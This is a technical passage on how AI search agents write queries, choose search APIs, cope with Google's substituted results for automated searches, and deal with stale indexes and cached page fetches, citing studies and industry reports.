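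Some of HyDE's benefit may come from facts the model already knows. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, used HyDE to find evidence for or against claims in FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. With GPT-4o-mini writing the hypothetical passages, HyDE raised the share of evidence retrieved in the first five results from 26.8% to 37.3%. The share was 40.0% when the passage contained a statement that followed from the correct evidence, and 23.4% when it did not.

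The second figure is below the 26.8% without HyDE, but HyDE may not have made those searches worse. The 26.8% covers all claims, and evidence for the claims on which GPT-4o-mini had little information may have been harder to find by any method. Still, the pattern held across seven models and three benchmarks with few exceptions, which suggests that HyDE helps least with new or obscure facts, where search is most needed.

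Web search APIs normally accept words, not embeddings, so developers can use HyDE in its original form only on an index they control, but they can add its invented passage to a keyword query. *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (2025) compared ways of doing this on 14 datasets and found that simply joining the passage to the query worked less well than choosing and weighting the added words. The biomedical search system described in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) avoids combining them by using the invented passage for embedding search and the original query for keyword search.

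### Parallel queries and sub-questions

Sending several versions of a query gives the agent more than one chance to find a page. If each of three queries had a 60% chance of finding the ferry operator's fares page, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would find it is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94.

The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because a model that misunderstands the question may repeat its mistake in all three queries. The agent also has to merge the results, and each search costs money.

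Decomposition helps when no single page answers the full question. For example, there may be no page that compares the ferry pass with the bridge toll, in which case rephrasing the question won't help. The agent can instead search for the fare and the toll separately and compare them itself, but the comparison fails if either search does.

Sometimes the agent cannot write the second query until it has read the results of the first. To find the age of the ferry operator's chief executive, for example, it first needs to find the executive's name. The system described in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* includes Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter model that splits a question into parts, evaluates the documents it retrieves and revises its queries over several rounds.

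Prompting a small model to decide when to search and to write its own queries does not necessarily work well. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on seven question-answering benchmarks using 7-billion-parameter models. Searching once with the original question gave an average accuracy of 30.4%, while IRCoT, which prompts the model to alternate between reasoning and searching, gave 23.9%.

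### Learning to write queries

Jin and colleagues' own method, Search-R1, teaches a model to search by reinforcement learning, which means that the model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to do what earned a reward. One attempt works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the question and, if it lacks a fact, writes a query between special markers.
2. A program detects the markers, runs the query and adds the top three passages to the text.
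3. The model reads the passages and either writes another query or answers.
4. The program compares the answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Nobody has to label a query as good or bad. A query becomes more likely if it tends to appear in successful attempts. In simplified form, training maximises

average reward − *β* × (distance from the original model),

where *β* sets the penalty for changing the model's behaviour too much. The calculation ignores the words of the retrieved passages, so that the model learns from its own reasoning and queries instead of learning to reproduce what it read. Without this precaution, Jin and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

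The full method scored 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for a single search. The gains were largest on questions that need several facts. On one such benchmark, Bamboogle, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 43.2%, while on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA it rose from 58.5% to 63.8%. Among 3-billion-parameter models, the best trained one averaged 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for a single search. The models also searched more often as training went on.

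These experiments used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they do not show how well the method works on the live web. Because the documents never change, the training does not specifically reward a model for looking for a fare's starting date or avoiding an outdated page. The reward is also the same whether an attempt finds the answer by searching or makes a useless query and answers correctly from memory.

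### What deployed assistants search for

Deployed assistants combine several of these methods. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT averaged 3.07 queries per prompt that led to a search, and DeepSeek averaged 2.63. Claude averaged fewer than either, and Grok averaged more. Some prompts led to far more than ten queries.

ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and used the results to write the next. When the researchers used newer models through the companies' APIs, only GPT-5.3-chat sent queries in parallel, and Grok, DeepSeek and Claude all sent one at a time. An assistant's search strategy may therefore depend on the software around the model as well as on the model, so API results may not apply to the consumer product.

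In the first round of queries, about 80% of the agents' search terms could be traced to the conversation history and 30% to the latest prompt, with some terms counted in both. Using the history helps with a follow-up such as "And for students?", which is unclear without the earlier messages, but it can also carry an irrelevant detail into a new search.

The queries tended to become more specific from one round to the next, with added dates, places and names. In the ferry example, an agent might go from "Easton ferry pass" to "Easton ferry adult monthly pass November 2026". The share of terms that came from neither the conversation nor the search results was small but grew in later rounds. The researchers found no dominant strategy among the platforms and did not test which one produced the best answers, so the findings do not show that more queries or more rounds mean better searching.

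### How rewriting goes wrong

A rewritten query can be worse than the user's own words, for example when the model adds the wrong year. A model whose training data ends in 2025 may write "Easton ferry pass price 2025", which favours pages with the old fare. Developers can make this mistake less likely by including today's date in the prompt. But even the correct year may not be enough, since a page headed "2026 fares" could list the $80 price that applied until the end of October.

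A rewrite can also keep a detail but change what it refers to. In an example from Ma and colleagues, ChatGPT shortened "What 2000 movie does the song 'All Star' appear in?" to *movie "All Star" 2000*. This no longer made clear that "All Star" was a song or that 2000 was the year of the film, and the search failed. The small trained model wrote *2000 movie "All Star" song*, and the search succeeded.

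Longer queries can drift off topic because each added word gives the engine something else to match. It may then rank a page about commuting in general above the operator's fares page. *AstroGenesis* suggests this may be why HyDE did worse when the user needed one particular paper. Since agents tend to add details as they search, a wrong detail in the first round could also narrow every later one.

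#### Unfamiliar subjects

Abe and colleagues tested what happens when a model expands a query on a subject it knows little about. They counted a question as familiar if the model answered it correctly without searching. They then compared adding related keywords, adding an invented answer, and paraphrasing. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on MS MARCO, a collection of real web queries. The first row shows the nDCG@10 score without expansion, and the other rows show how much each method changed it.

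| Method | Keyword search, unfamiliar | Keyword search, familiar | Embedding search, unfamiliar | Embedding search, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 27.2 | 20.1 | 44.1 | 38.6 |
| Related keywords | −1.6 | +1.6 | −8.6 | −4.4 |
| Invented answer | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| Paraphrase | 0.0 | +1.8 | −7.1 | −3.4 |

With keyword search, an invented answer improved results on subjects familiar to the model and slightly hurt them on others. With embedding search, all three methods made results worse, especially on unfamiliar questions. The harm was greatest for "what" and "who" questions, because invented answers to these often contain names, which search engines weight heavily. "How" questions still benefited from expansion under keyword search, even when unfamiliar.

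The paper's title overstates some of its results. On the Google questions, adding an invented answer improved keyword search by 7.4 points for unfamiliar questions, compared with 9.4 for familiar ones. The models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, were also old and wrote their expansions without access to search results. Fewer questions are unfamiliar to current models, and they can correct a query after a poor first search. But events after a model's training cutoff are still unfamiliar to it, so the problem remains.

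*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) proposes handling unfamiliar subjects by training the rewriter on documents from the relevant field before it learns to write queries. This suits a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals, better than the open web, where an unfamiliar subject may be too recent to appear in the training documents.

#### Ambiguous terms

An agent may also resolve an ambiguity when it rewrites a query, without telling the user. If the user writes "Easton" and the agent searches for "Easton, Maryland ferry", the results will all be about Maryland and won't indicate that the user may have meant another town.

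To measure this, Abe and colleagues used AmbigDocs, a set of questions about names that several people, places or things share. The table shows how expansion changed recall, measured as the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the first 100 results. The embedding search used the E5 model.

| Method | Keyword search, 2–3 meanings | Keyword search, 4 or more | Embedding search, 2–3 meanings | Embedding search, 4 or more |
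|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 76.9 | 60.0 | 86.9 | 70.1 |
| Related keywords | +0.9 | −0.5 | −28.6 | −34.1 |
| Invented answer | +1.8 | 0.0 | −25.6 | −31.4 |
| Paraphrase | +3.8 | +3.6 | −32.2 | −37.6 |

The losses were generally larger for names with more meanings. Expansion mostly helped retrieve documents about the popular meanings, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The exception was paraphrasing with keyword search, which helped with both popular and obscure meanings. With embedding search, however, paraphrasing lost the most documents, so it is not a safe choice for every engine.

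The effect was weaker on AmbigQA, where many ambiguities concern dates or answer types instead of names. Expansion improved keyword search for its ambiguous questions too. The researchers suggest that documents about two dates of the same event resemble each other, whereas documents about two people with the same name may have nothing else in common.

An agent can guard against this by searching with the user's original term first and adding a detail only when the conversation or the results support it. If the results show two Eastons with ferries, the agent can cover both or ask the user.

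#### Queries that contain the answer

Searching for "Easton ferry monthly pass $80" to check a fare favours pages that list $80. If the search returns three old travel guides, the agent may conclude that it has confirmed its guess. The PayPal error described earlier followed this pattern, with the former chief executive's name in the query. HyDE carries the same risk because its invented passage contains a guess by design.

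The habit appears to be common in long searches. On the benchmark LiveBrowseComp, over half of agents' queries came from the model's own hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis is a reasonable way to search when the clues are vague, as long as the agent also looks for evidence against it. For a fact that may have changed, a neutral query such as "Easton ferry current fares" is safer because it can retrieve an answer that differs from the model's hypothesis.

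### What rewriting cannot repair

Better queries do not ensure better answers, even when they find the right text. On AmbigNQ, Ma and colleagues found that the trained rewriter raised the share of questions whose retrieved text contained the answer from 76.4% to 82.2%, but raised the share answered correctly only from 45.8% to 47.8%. Even on questions where the original query had retrieved the answer, ChatGPT got just 58.4% right. Exact matching makes this figure too low because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, but some of the errors must have come from how the model used the text.

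Rewriting a query also cannot supply information that the user left out. An agent can search for both adult and student passes, but it cannot determine which one the user is entitled to buy, however it words the query. Nor does rewriting help with questions on which the agent never searches, which accounted for 36 of GPT-5-mini's 91 errors in Kale's test.

Even a perfect query cannot retrieve a page that is missing from the search index or update an old copy stored there.

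## Choosing a search API and checking what it returns

An agent's search API determines which index its queries reach and how much of each page the agent receives. Since September 2026, companies that scrape Google's results have had to deal with result pages whose links differ from those a person would see.

### Kinds of service

Some search engines sell access to their own index, as Brave does through its Search API. An agent that uses such an API relies on one company for both crawling and ranking.

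Other companies scrape results by sending automated searches to an engine such as Google and copying what comes back. A prominent example is SerpApi, which, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), disguises its searches as those of ordinary users and sells the results to customers including Nvidia, Adobe and Perplexity. Scraping gives an agent Google's rankings without Google's consent, so the agent may stop getting results whenever Google changes its defences against scraping.

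Model companies also build search into their own products and APIs. Built-in search takes the least work for a developer, and in one test GPT-5.4 did better with OpenAI's own search than with a third party's. But the developer usually cannot choose the index or see everything the model received. The model company may also rely on scraping. Practical Ecommerce's *Google's Redirects Blur Search Rankings* describes SerpApi as a scraper that ChatGPT uses to retrieve search results.

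Developers cannot always tell which kind of service they are buying. Tavily and Firecrawl, for example, sell search to people who build AI agents, and a customer has to ask whose index the results come from.

### What the agent receives

The API also determines how much text an agent gets from a page before opening it. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) requested up to ten results per query from Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. Brave returned a description and extra extracts from the page, while Firecrawl returned only a description. Including the title and address, a result averaged roughly 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Brave, 240 from Tavily and 140 from Firecrawl.

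Tavily and Firecrawl can also send the full text of each page along with the results. This saves the agent a step but gives the model much more to read. Selvam and Ghosh turned this option off so that the agent had to choose which pages to open.

The results shown to the agent had no separate field for a page's date, so the agent could see a date only if it appeared in the snippet or in extra data from the search service. The researchers set Brave and Firecrawl to return results for the United States, but that setting is too broad to distinguish between American places named Easton.

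### Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl compared

Selvam and Ghosh tested whether developers can treat search APIs as interchangeable. They gave one GPT-5.4 agent 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a benchmark of 254 questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. The agent answered every question once with each of three APIs. Its instructions, ten-round limit and program for opening pages stayed the same.

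Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then judged each result the agent had seen. It counted a result as supporting evidence only if someone could use it to work out the correct answer to that question, not if it merely contained the right words.

| Measure | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
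| Further questions with supporting evidence only on an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions with supporting evidence in the first search | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Questions where the top result of the first search was supporting evidence | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Average searches per question | 2.29 | 2.74 | 2.51 |
| Questions on which the agent asked to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Median tokens of search results per question | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

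The agent was about equally accurate with each API, but the APIs gave it different evidence. Before the agent opened any pages, Brave's results contained a usable answer almost twice as often as the others' did. Tavily was more likely to list supporting evidence first, which would suit an agent that opens only the first result. With Firecrawl, the agent saw the least text and asked to open pages for the most questions.

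Brave's advantage may come from returning more text rather than better pages. Per 1,000 tokens of search results, Firecrawl returned supporting evidence for 0.053 questions, Brave for 0.033 and Tavily for 0.027. The researchers did not give the agent equal amounts of text from each service, so they could not separate the two explanations.

Brave's additional evidence did not lead to more correct answers. Across whole runs, the agent saw supporting evidence on 33 questions with Brave but answered 25 correctly, so it got at least eight of the 33 wrong. With Firecrawl, it saw such evidence on 19 questions and answered 26 correctly, so for at least seven of its correct answers, the judge considered no single result sufficient. The agent may have combined several results or already known those answers.

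In one failure with Brave, the question was how many times the singer Blake Shelton had won a television contest as a coach from 2015 to 2023. One snippet listed his five wins in that period, but the snippets around it repeated his lifetime total of nine. The agent answered "nine" without opening any page.

#### The contradiction ratio

To measure how much misleading material came with the evidence, Selvam and Ghosh divided the number of results that contradicted the correct answer by the number that supported it. They counted only results that the agent saw as snippets and did not open, and counted a result again each time it reappeared. The ratios were

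Brave: 89 / 97 ≈ 0.92

Tavily: 58 / 31 ≈ 1.87

Firecrawl: 70 / 27 ≈ 2.59.

With Firecrawl, the agent therefore received more than two contradicting snippets for every supporting one. This ratio is misleading on its own because it can be high either when a service returns many contradictions or when it returns little support. Tavily returned the fewest contradicting results, and they affected the fewest questions (21, compared with 27 for Brave and 28 for Firecrawl). Its ratio was still twice Brave's because it returned so little support.

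#### How far the comparison goes

A sample of 100 questions leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the difference in correct answers is −9 to +9 between Brave and Tavily and −10 to +8 between Brave and Firecrawl, so either service could be several points better or worse than Brave. The contradiction ratios are also imprecise, with overlapping intervals of 0.49 to 1.73 for Brave, 0.83 to 4.47 for Tavily and 1.11 to 8.00 for Firecrawl. Brave's 14-question lead in early evidence is more certain, with an interval of 4 to 24 over Tavily and 6 to 22 over Firecrawl.

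The researchers tested the services one after another on the morning of 17 May 2026 instead of alternating between them, so a change in the web or in a service during those hours could have affected the results. They also used only one agent, and a different one might make better use of Brave's long snippets or open Firecrawl's pages more selectively. They relied on a single judge as well. One researcher checked 180 of the judge's labels by hand and found that 174 cases were clear and that the judge was right in 164 of these.

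The three services also led to correct answers on different sets of questions, despite their similar totals. Only 10 questions were answered correctly with all three services, while 44 were answered correctly with at least one.

### Substituted Google results

The comparison took place four months before a large change in what Google returns to automated searches. Substituted results are normal-looking result pages that an engine gives to automated searches, with links that differ from what a person would see. The trade calls them "poisoned SERPs" (search engine results pages). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining poisoned SERP*, uses the phrase in an older, unrelated sense, for result pages on which criminals have placed malware or scams.

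Most of the evidence comes from rank trackers, companies that regularly repeat the same Google searches and tell website owners where their sites appear. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* covers 29.9 million searches. For each keyword, Nozzle defined the usual sites as those that appeared on at least 60% of the keyword's result pages between 20 August and 9 September. It counted a result page as altered if fewer than half of the keyword's usual sites appeared anywhere on it.

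Requests to Google began failing in large numbers on 13 September, and the first altered pages appeared on 20 September among the requests that succeeded. From 13 September to 21 October, 22.6% of the searches that Nozzle could fully judge had an altered first or second page, compared with 0.28% before. The share reached 43.5% on 30 September, fell to between 4% and 6% in mid-October and rose again to 35.7% on 21 October.

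An agent that takes ten results will usually see only the first page, which Google altered less often. Nozzle found altered second pages one and a half times as often as altered first pages, and three-fifths of the altered second pages followed a first page that looked normal. If *x* is the share of searches with an altered first page, then

*x* + (3/5 × 1.5*x*) = 1.9*x* = 22.6%,

which makes *x* about 12%. Before it counted second pages, Nozzle had published a figure of 8.0% for the period to 9 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*.

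An altered page kept only 22.3% of the sites from the previous search for the same keyword, compared with 88.1% for a normal page. Social networks and forums often replaced the missing sites. In the ferry example, the operator's fares page might disappear, leaving a forum thread where someone mentions paying $80.

Some results pages matched only part of the query. In Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb*, a search for "easy strawberry jam" returned links about a television series called *Easy*, although the AI-written summary at the top of the page still gave a jam recipe. Nozzle examined 248 million searches and found this fault in 13.9% of those since 16 September, with a peak of 39.9% on 28 September. Half of the faulty pages had results that matched just one word of the query. Adding the 13.9% to the 22.6% would double-count pages that showed both faults.

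Other companies report the same problem on different scales. AccuRanker, a Danish rank tracker, saw a sharp rise in altered results late on 24 September, and smaller waves from January 2026. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) gives a range for the several data suppliers the company monitors. Rijo's *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (2026) describes a daily estimate published by DemandSphere, which sells search data.

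| Company | What it counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle | Searches with an altered first or second page | 22.6% on average, 43.5% at the peak |
| Nozzle | Searches with results that ignored part of the query | 13.9% on average, 39.9% at the peak |
| AccuRanker | First attempts at a desktop search on its worst day, 24 October | 40% |
| AccuRanker | Desktop keywords still altered after its checks on the same day | 3.2% |
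| DemandSphere | Result pages collected each day | About 11% |
| Ahrefs | Search results, depending on the data supplier | 5% to 20% |

The companies used different definitions, but some of the variation is probably real. AccuRanker found that two searches for the same keyword at the same moment could return different pages, and concluded that Google decides whether to alter results by browser session rather than by keyword. How often a company receives altered results would then depend on how it collects them. For the same reason, these percentages don't measure how often search agents receive altered results.

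Agents may receive altered results if their API scrapes Google. Ramadhan (2026), in *What We're Seeing in Google's "Poisoned" Search Results*, confirmed that SerpApi's Google service had returned altered results on first and later pages and was still doing so intermittently in November. In the company's shopping service, the top four results for an iPhone search were other products. Ramadhan adds that observers have seen similar behaviour on Bing. An API that uses its own index avoids this risk, but that index may be incomplete or out of date.

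Goodwin (2026) reported on 27 October, in *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools*, that Semrush, a large supplier of search data, had also confirmed the problem. According to Ramadhan, Semrush found that some results pages contained plainly irrelevant links, while others began with relevant links and became only loosely related further down. An agent may well recognise a results page about the wrong subject and search again, but it is less likely to notice that a mostly relevant page lacks the one official source it needed.

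### Why an agent may not notice

When an engine blocks a request, the program receives an error or a CAPTCHA and can report that the search failed, but a substituted page looks like a successful search. Of the pages that ignored part of a query, 99.8% still showed the full query in the page title.

Rank trackers detect the change by comparing each page with the keyword's history. AccuRanker counts a first page as altered if its top ten results include fewer than half of the sites from the day before and fewer than half of those from the day after. The second comparison excludes lasting changes in the rankings. These one-day changes occurred in at most about one in 1,000 daily checks in 2025.

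An agent usually can't make either comparison. If it searches for "Easton ferry monthly pass November 2026" for the first time, it has no record that the operator's site normally comes first, and its user will not wait until tomorrow to see whether the site returns. Ramadhan describes the same difficulty for SerpApi, whose customers often send queries it has never seen. Even a successful check on one query is little evidence about the next, because the problem varies by keyword.

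### What is known about the cause

There is good evidence that automated searches received different results. Several competing companies observed this independently, and Nozzle published paired screenshots of the same searches taken a few days apart. The exact rates are less certain because all of these companies sell the kind of data that Google is disrupting, so they have an interest in blaming Google for gaps in their data and in presenting their own filters as effective. For example, AccuRanker credits its own staff with the fall in altered results after each wave, and DemandSphere responded with a new feature that shows customers its error rates.

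Google's motive can only be inferred. Schwartz (2026), in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, assumes that Google is really targeting AI bots and SerpApi, and that rank trackers are affected incidentally. DemandSphere's chief executive, Ray Grieselhuber, says that Google does not want AI companies to use its results to answer questions. AccuRanker calls this one possible explanation. The timing fits, since the altered pages followed a period of heavier blocking, but Google could also be giving a cheaper, lower-quality search to traffic it distrusts.

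According to Rijo, Google had not publicly commented on the blocking or the altered results by 19 October. On 2 December, *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) linked the disruption to new Google reports on its efforts against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Because those reports concern the copying of models rather than search results, they are at most indirect evidence of why the results changed.

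### Changes in access

Official access to large search indexes has become harder to buy. In August 2025, Microsoft closed its Bing Search APIs, which Nakano et al. and Ma et al. had used in their experiments. Its suggested replacement passes Bing results to a model on Microsoft's cloud rather than to the developer. Google's Custom Search JSON API no longer accepts new customers, and existing customers have until 1 January 2027 to switch to an alternative.

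Google has also made scraping harder. In 2025 it removed a setting that put 100 results on one page, so collecting 100 results now takes about ten requests. In July 2026 it began testing links to addresses beginning google.com/goto, which forward the visitor to the real page. A program has to follow such a link to learn where it goes. Practical Ecommerce reported that AI platforms were citing the forwarding address, which prevents readers from seeing the source at a glance. These links could also prevent an agent from recognising an official site before opening it. Schwartz says rank trackers found them easy to handle compared with the altered results.

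Scrapers often send their requests through household internet connections, called residential proxies, so that automated searches look like they come from ordinary users. In July 2026 the scraping industry lost NetNut, one of the largest proxy networks. Grieselhuber said that US authorities appeared to have seized it with Google's help amid allegations that it was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. NetNut's parent company disputes the allegations.

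Google has been less successful in court. It sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose material appeared in the results.

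Novaknown reports that the dismissal was final for ordinary search results but allowed Google to pursue the rest of its case. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* that in August Google added to its complaint the terms on which it licenses content. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November and gave Google 21 days to try again.

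These rulings do not require Google to give scrapers accurate results. The heaviest blocking began nearly two months after SerpApi's first victory, so a developer who chooses a scraping service should plan for interruptions even if the service keeps winning in court.

### Checks for builders

A developer can monitor an API, as SerpApi does with its own, by running control queries, which are searches whose top results rarely change. Examples might include searches for a government department's official site or a widely used program's documentation. The developer records the sites that usually appear for each query, repeats the queries on a schedule and raises an alarm when fewer than half of those sites appear. False alarms should be uncommon, since only 0.28% of Nozzle's searches failed a similar test before September.

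The number of control queries matters. If an API returns altered pages for 5% of searches, independently of one another, the chance that 20 control queries will reveal at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With 60 queries, the chance rises to about 0.95. The control queries should use the same account, location and settings as the agent, because the rate depends on how the service collects its results. These queries can reveal a period when an API performs badly, but not whether the answer to a particular question relies on an altered page.

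After each search, the agent can check whether the results cover the important words of the query. If it searched for "Easton ferry monthly pass" and none of the titles or snippets mentions a ferry, it should discard the results and try again. This check catches results that match only one word of the query. It will miss results that look relevant but leave out the usual sites, and it will reject some good results that use different words.

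When an answer matters, the agent can send the same query twice in separate sessions and compare the results. Two normal lists should share most of their sites. If they share fewer than half, at least one is suspect, and a third search or a different engine may show which. This check roughly doubles the cost of searching, and it doesn't work if the API returns a saved copy of its first response. Retrying may also fail when Google has cut a result page short. AccuRanker found that this fault, unlike substitution, is tied to the query rather than the session and can last for hours.

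Neither check is necessary if the agent already knows which site should have the answer. It can open the ferry operator's site directly.

Before choosing an API, a developer can repeat the comparison by Selvam and Ghosh on a small sample of questions from the agent's users. For each service, a person or a model marks which results support the correct answer and which contradict it. If the snippets often contain the answer, the agent may need to open fewer pages. If the evidence is usually in the first result, the agent can open that result by default. Selvam and Ghosh present such rules as ideas to test on new questions, because their experiment did not show that any of them improves accuracy or reduces cost.

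The developer should also store the raw results of each search with the time, the settings and any search ID the service provides. SerpApi asks customers for this ID when they report an unexpected result. Without a stored copy, nobody can later tell whether a wrong answer came from an altered page or from the model misreading a normal one.

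## Keeping the evidence current: crawling, index freshness and dates

Even genuine results from a search API come from an index, and a page can change at any time after the crawler has copied it. Several delays separate a change on the web from its appearance in an agent's results. The crawler has to discover a new page, usually by following a link from a page it already knows, or revisit a known page after it changes. No engine can revisit the whole web at once. The engine then has to extract the text from the new copy and add it to the index. Finally, the page has to rank high enough for the agent to see it.

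### The crawl model

Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how the delay between crawls affects an index. They defined freshness as the share of stored pages that match their live versions at a given moment. They assumed that a page changes at random at an average rate *λ*, and that each change is independent of the last, which mathematicians call a Poisson process. The chance that a copy still matches the live page *t* days after a crawl is then e^(−*λt*). If the crawler returns every *I* days, the average over the whole interval is

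freshness = (1 − e^(−*λI*)) / (*λI*).

The product *λI* is the average number of changes between two visits. With weekly visits, a page that changes once a day has *λI* = 7, and its copy is current for

(1 − e^(−7)) / 7 ≈ 0.14

of the time. For a page that changes once a month, *λI* is 7/30, or about 0.233, and the share is

(1 − e^(−0.233)) / 0.233 ≈ 0.89.

Freshness counts a copy that is an hour out of date the same as one that is a year out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina therefore also calculated the expected age of a copy. A current copy has an age of zero, and the age of an outdated one is the time since the page first changed after the crawl. The average is

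age = *I* × [1/2 − 1/(*λI*) + (1 − e^(−*λI*)) / (*λI*)²].

The table applies both formulas to a crawler that visits every seven days.

| Average time between changes | Share of the time the copy is current | Average age of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 14% | 2.6 days |
| One week | 63% | 22 hours |
| One month | 89% | 6 hours |
| One year | 99% | 32 minutes |

These averages understate the risk for a user who asks just after a change. Suppose the ferry operator changes its fares page once a year. With weekly crawls, the indexed copy is current 99% of the time, but one day after a fare rise there is a 6 in 7 chance that it shows the old fare. The ferry user asked nine days after the rise, when the chance with monthly crawls is 70%. People may well be more likely to ask about a fare when it has just changed, so the share of outdated answers could be much higher than the share of outdated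 copies.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by crawling about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from 17 February to 24 June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model's prediction. The daily crawl could not detect more than one change to a page per day, and four months was too short to study pages that rarely change.

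Real changes are not entirely random. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites evidence that most pages change during US working hours. A fare, too, usually changes on an announced date. Still, random change remains the most standard assumption in research on crawling, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025).

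### Which pages to crawl most often

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change always gives a crawler lower freshness than visiting every page equally often, unless all pages change at the same rate.

A small example shows why. One page changes once at some point each day, another changes once in each ninth of the day, and the crawler can make only one visit a day. If it visits the slower page at midday, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the page has already changed, and if so, the new copy stays current for the remaining half-day. The visit therefore adds an expected 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day during which the copy is current. Visiting the faster page halfway through one of its intervals adds only 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

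The schedule that keeps the most copies current can leave out the pages that change most often. For five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a budget of five visits a day, freshness is highest when the crawler visits them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina used the change rates from their 1999 crawl to predict freshness for an engine that visits its pages once a month on average. They predicted that 12% of the copies would be current if the engine visited pages in proportion to how often they change, 57% if it visited all pages equally often, and 62% if it used the best schedule.

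An engine that followed this schedule would neglect some of the pages that agents most need search for, such as those with live prices or scores. An engine designed to minimise age instead would visit fast-changing pages slightly more often than others. It could also give more weight to important pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina's preliminary result was that a page that matters twice as much deserves more visits, but not necessarily twice as many. Search companies keep most details of their schedules secret, so a developer cannot use the model to calculate how current a commercial index is.

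### Measurements of index delay

Most independent measurements of whole indexes are old. Cho and Garcia-Molina cite a 1999 study in *Nature* that found popular engines took up to six months to index a new page and up to 14% of their links were broken.

Lewandowski, Wahlig and Meyer-Bautor (2005), in *The Freshness of Web search engines' databases*, tracked for six weeks 38 websites that changed every day. The pages printed the current date, so the researchers could read the age of each engine's copy. According to Cutts, in *Measuring freshness*, Google's copy was at most one day old in just under 83% of the checks, compared with 48% for Microsoft's MSN and about 42% for Yahoo. But only MSN updated every page within 20 days.

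In *A three-year study on the freshness of Web search engine databases*, Lewandowski repeated the test in 2006 and 2007 and added pages that changed irregularly. The most up-to-date engine differed from year to year, and no engine had an ideal way of keeping its index fresh. A single comparison of engines may therefore soon be out of date.

There appears to be no comparable independent study of the search APIs that agents use now. Brave, Tavily, Firecrawl and others may differ greatly in how quickly they pick up a change, but developers have only the companies' own descriptions to judge by. A developer could easily repeat the 2005 test by choosing some pages that print the date of their last change, searching for them every day and comparing the date in the returned text with the one on the live page.

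### Cached and live pages

The service that opens a page for an agent may return a copy it saved earlier (a cached fetch) instead of fetching the page live from the website. Chen and colleagues found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused saved pages across customers, so the age of the copy an agent receives can depend on when another customer last requested that page.

They also measured the delay on websites they did not control. Every 45 minutes for about three days, they asked each service for public numbers that only increase, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. On most of the sites, Google's typical answer was almost current. OpenAI's was about one hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. When a fetch failed, however, Google sometimes returned an old number, typically more than a day out of date.

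Freshness was harder to judge for ordinary pages. Chen and colleagues asked about 90 homepages that change often. Anthropic's reported fetch times showed that 65% of its answers used a copy more than an hour old and 7% used one more than a week old. For the other services, the researchers could not reliably tell an outdated answer from a misquoted page. A citation also did not show that the service had read the page. xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it said it could not read the page.

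Fetching a page again does not always update the answer. After a test page changed, OpenAI's service requested the new version but still answered from the old one in about 60% of follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the service may answer from its stored copy while refreshing it for the next question. Errors can persist too, as when Anthropic's service kept reporting a repaired page as broken throughout a test lasting up to about 11 hours.

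Website owners can do little about this. They can send a Cache-Control instruction, which sets how long others may reuse a copy, but the three services largely ignored it. The main exception was Anthropic, which from 17 October 2026 fetched the researchers' pages again if they were marked "no-store".

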